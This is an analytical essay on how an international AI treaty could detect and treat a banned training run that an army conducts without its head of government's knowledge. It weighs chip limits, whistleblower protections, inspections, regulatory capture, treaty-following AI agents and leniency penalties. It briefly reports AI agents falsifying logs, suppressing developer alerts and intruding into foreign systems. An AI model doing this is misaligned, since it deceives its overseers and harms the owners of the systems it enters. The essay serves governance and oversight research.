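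Another of their proposals, limiting the speed of connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, would work better here. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. To get around the limit, the colonel's staff would have to rewire about sixteen groups, probably in view of cameras. It would obstruct a disobedient officer as much as a dishonest president. The limit needs no access to the army's software, so a president could impose it on his own army without making officers reveal what they compute.

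Scher and Thiergart expect verification to require "some participation from monitored countries", and most of their mechanisms need years of development. Verification is easier if a country's leader wants to catch the violator, because the leader can order the army to accept equipment that a hostile government would resist. But the technical layers would record only what the chips did, and perhaps whose account started the job, so they would not show what the leader knew.

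### Staff who report the run

Many people usually know about a large training run. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 85 people had an independent 2% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 82%. With 20 people the chance would be 33%, and with three, the number who kept the CIA's toxin, it would be 6%. These figures are only illustrative, because an army chooses people it trusts for secret work and their decisions are not independent. Punishing one person can deter the others from reporting. Teams may also shrink as AI does more of the engineering.

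Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, and arranging regular meetings between employees and verifiers. If everyone attends, going to a meeting does not identify anyone as an informer. The declarations would matter even more in an unsanctioned run, because engineers on a military base may assume that the president approved their work and not think to report it. If they saw that the country's declaration described their building as a logistics centre, they would learn that somebody was lying.

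The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It would protect whistleblowers, including public officials, contractors and suppliers, as well as relatives who help them or are at risk. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that would silence them, forbid their prosecution, offer them asylum, and treat retaliation as a breach of the treaty. The protection would cover reports to the ISIA or to any member government, so a soldier could describe a secret base to a rival member government and his own country could not prosecute him for it.

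Few armies would accept this. A narrower rule, closer to what Baker and colleagues have in mind, would protect only confidential reports about whether specific declarations are true. It would probably bring in fewer reports, but governments would be much more likely to sign it.

The draft also requires national reporting channels that are compatible with the ISIA's. If every report went to both at once, the ISIA would hold a dated copy, and the government could not deny having received the report. The copy would show when the national office learned of the training run, but not whether anyone told the president. Without the ISIA's copy, a national channel might make things worse, because a report could go straight to the officers accused in it.

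Interviews could supply better evidence about the chain of command. But Baker and colleagues would limit them to a narrow list of agreed questions to protect secrets, and the list would probably not include who gave the order. Treaty negotiators could add a question such as "Who told you that this work was authorised?" An innocent president would lose little by allowing it, but the army would object that the answers reveal how it is organised.

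Foreign intelligence agencies might overhear a colonel and a minister agreeing to hide a violation from their president. This would be the best evidence, but the government that had it might not want to reveal how it got it, and other countries could not easily check it. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Private informants can also expose violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, after which inspectors found violations.

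A good tip could lead to an inspection on demand. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can start one within 12 hours of giving notice, and the country cannot refuse. The draft AI treaty allows 24 hours and requires the approval of a majority of the ISIA's 15-member council. The president in this case might first learn of the run from the demand. The other parties would learn more from what he did in those hours than from any statement. He could order the army in writing to open the gate, and if it refused, the inspectors outside would see that he had given the order and lost control of the base.

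In the later draft by Scher and colleagues, the founding members of the council are the United States and China. If the base were in either country, the accused government would be one of only two judges. Scher and colleagues list covert "state-backed" projects inside member countries among the main threats to their agreement, but do not distinguish projects that a president backs from those that only his army backs.

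### Certifying a whole country

An international body could also certify national regulators instead of checking each laboratory. Wasil and colleagues credit Trager and colleagues (2023) with the idea of certifying national licensing agencies. A certifier would examine a country's laws and enforcement agency, and certified countries would then supervise their own companies. This has a clear advantage for unsanctioned violations because the certifier would check whether a government is trying to control its own people before anything goes wrong, whereas under the law of due diligence those efforts are assessed only after a breach.

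Certification might achieve nothing for a run in a military data centre. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence and national security from its survey, partly because countries frequently exempt them from their AI laws. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems that companies sell exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Other rules may apply, but governments often don't publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they exist. A country could therefore earn certification with excellent rules for its companies and none for its army.

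A certifier could close part of this gap by asking each country whether anyone from outside the defence ministry can enter a military data centre without warning, and whether that person reports to the head of government. A country could answer both questions without revealing what its army computes. If either answer was no, the other parties would know before any breach that the head of government had no independent source of information about the army.

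### A regulator that gives way step by step

Certification also assumes that a regulator that performs well when examined will continue to do so. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group Control AI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI systems. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce it, and could stop training runs, withdraw licences and prosecute offenders.

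A red-team exercise looking for ways the plan could fail tested it against China's political system. In the scenario, China signs the treaty and its regulators follow it at first. Under pressure from ministries, local governments and companies, they then make small concessions, such as under-reporting one training run and accepting a deliberately weak test of one model. The concessions accumulate until a leading laboratory is close to superintelligence and the regulators are either unaware or complicit.

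The same process could hide the run in the military data centre. A regulator who had overlooked three smaller breaches would have a personal reason not to report a fourth, because an investigation would uncover the others. The president might never hear of any of them. Even if the regulator's files survived, they would show a series of minor favours, and it would be hard to tell whether somebody senior had asked for them.

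The red-team has evidence for one part of its argument, that local governments protect local firms. Between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution and disabled monitors. This changed only when the central government sent inspectors who bypassed local officials. Most of the rise in eastern China's illegal CFC-11 emissions came from around the same two provinces in much the same years. The rest of the red-team's story is invented, so it shows how regulatory capture could happen but not how likely it is. Regulators in other countries face the same problem, because they also depend on the firms they supervise for expertise and future jobs.

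The exercise recommends giving less weight to regulators' formal independence and more to their competence and openness, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where Chinese agencies work alongside the IAEA. An international body could also give local offices equipment and training, which would let it see what they do without accusing them of anything. Direct central control might help too, but it would make matters worse if the central government decided to cheat. It would also do little in this case, because armies are usually already under central control and the president still has not heard about the violation.

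### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different safeguard, for a future in which AI agents do much of a state's work. Developers would design the agents to follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. The agents would refuse to start the run whether the order came from the colonel or secretly from the president, so the safeguard would not depend on knowing who ordered the run.

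The article covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies. The laboratory in this case is private, so its agents might have no such restriction even though they work on an army base. The colonel could also use an older agent or have engineers remove the restriction. An agent can only refuse what it recognises, so a laboratory could divide the run into parts that each looked lawful. Agents in the 2026 incidents also falsified logs and suppressed alerts that their developer relied on, which is another reason for doubt. Scher and Thiergart think that, with a few years of research, developers could probably build agents that respect such principles at today's level of ability, but that it might be extremely difficult with much more capable systems.

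Nobody outside the base would also learn of a refusal unless the agent reported it. Baker and colleagues mention that automated engineers could be trained both to refuse and to report violations. Someone determined to cheat could remove this training, but would need help from people who might talk. Inspectors who found an agent with its restriction removed could also infer that somebody at the site knew the work was forbidden and went ahead. The colonel could then hardly claim to have misread the treaty, though the altered agent would not show whether the president was involved.

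*Treaty-Following AI* argues that states should be legally responsible for what these AI agents do, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles. This reading would settle the question of state responsibility for highly independent systems, which Boutin leaves partly open. It would change little for an army's agents, because the state is already responsible through the officers who deployed them.

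### What the US-China incident channel can do

The communication channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is the only one of these measures that both governments have accepted in principle. Neither has explained which incidents it covers. If it covered suspected training runs, the other government could use it to tell the president directly, which inspections and chip reports cannot do alone. A message with the location of the base would give him a chance to act, and afterwards he could not claim ignorance. The message would have to go to his own office, because if the defence ministry staffed the channel, the warning would go to the people it was about.

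The more likely use is for AI agents that break into foreign systems. Suppose an American company's agent enters the control system of a Chinese power grid. Washington calls to say that it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. Beijing would have more reason to believe this if Washington also handed over the stolen passwords, the list of affected machines and the agent's logs, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would be reluctant to lose the access it had gained. The offer would be stronger evidence if it came before China had noticed the intrusion, since an undetected attacker has no reason to invent an accident.

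Even then the proof would be incomplete. An attacker could surrender one way into the grid and keep another. The accused side supplies the logs, and the agent might have falsified them. Independent investigators could check some of this, but a government might not let foreigners examine a company that also works for its intelligence agencies.

To report a violation early through the channel, a president also has to know about it, and he may not if companies have no duty to tell him. OpenAI took at least 44 days to trace the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal to its own agent, and it revealed its part in the attack on Hugging Face although California's AI law did not require it to. Both countries would therefore first need domestic laws that set a short deadline for companies to report intrusions by their agents and give them some protection from having the reports used against them.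 Armies and intelligence agencies would need a similar duty, which would be harder to pass into law and much harder to check. Without such laws, the absence of a call would be very weak evidence that no violation had occurred.

### Strict supervision and leniency for reporting

The proposals do not settle how harshly to treat a government that reports a run it had not known about. One option is to penalize governments heavily for poor supervision, whether or not the president knew of the breach, but much more lightly if they find and report it themselves. In the audit model, the heavy penalty encourages inspections and the lighter one encourages reporting. The If Anyone Builds It draft contains neither rule. Its council could choose to be lenient, but an official deciding whether to tell the president about a breach could not count on that.

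The main objection is that leniency would encourage governments to stage confessions. A president could order a banned training run, wait until the model was finished, and then announce that he had discovered a rogue laboratory. He could accept the reduced penalty and keep what his engineers had learned. Pakistan's treatment of A. Q. Khan after his televised confession shows how a government can present one man as solely responsible and keep him away from foreign investigators.

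The seriousness of the objection depends on the size of the reduced penalty. Let V be the model's value to the government. Some of that value remains after the government deletes the model, because engineers remember their methods. Let k be the share that remains, P the expected penalty for staying silent, and L the reduced penalty.

A president who genuinely discovers a run gains V − P by hiding it and kV − L by reporting it, so he reports it only if L is less than P − (1 − k)V. A president who stages a discovery gains kV − L, ignoring the cost of the run, so he loses by staging one if L is more than kV. Both conditions can hold together only if V is less than P.

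Suppose the expected penalty is 60, as in the audit model, and the AI model is worth 40 to the government, which keeps a quarter of that value after deletion. An honest president will report the violation if the reduced penalty for reporting is below 30, and a dishonest one gains nothing by staging a discovery if that penalty is above 10. A reduced penalty of 20 meets both conditions. If the AI model is worth 100, no penalty meets both, because even a pardon would not induce an honest president to report. He would lose 75 by giving up the AI model and avoid an expected penalty of only 60.

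The condition V < P is almost the same as the condition for deterring a president from ordering a secret run at all. Leniency therefore does not make up for weak detection. It can encourage honest reports without rewarding false ones only if the treaty can already deter ordered violations. Otherwise, any penalty light enough to produce honest reports would also make staging worthwhile.

But nobody knows k. If three-quarters of the model's value survived deletion, the right penalty in the first example would lie between 30 and 50, and a penalty of 20 would reward a staged discovery. The parties could reduce this risk by granting leniency only if the government deleted the model in front of inspectors, gave up the chips and stopped the engineers from doing similar work, which would lower what a cheat can keep. The government would also have to report the site before anyone else had mentioned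 it.

The most important condition would be that investigators have access to the people a government blames for a violation. An officer who acted on orders would have good reason to say so if investigators offered him a lighter sentence and protection abroad, while one who acted alone would have no order to report. A president who planned to have a subordinate falsely confess to acting alone would therefore have to rely on that person's silence. The parties could refuse leniency to any government that denied them access.

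Neither penalty deters the colonel. He would need to fear prison himself, and his subordinates would need to know that they could report him safely. Heavy penalties could also weaken a president who is trying to bring his army under control, which was one reason Western governments went easy on Gorbachev and Yeltsin. That favors reducing the penalty as the president takes specific steps, such as dismissing the colonel or admitting inspectors to other bases, rather than because he says he was deceived.
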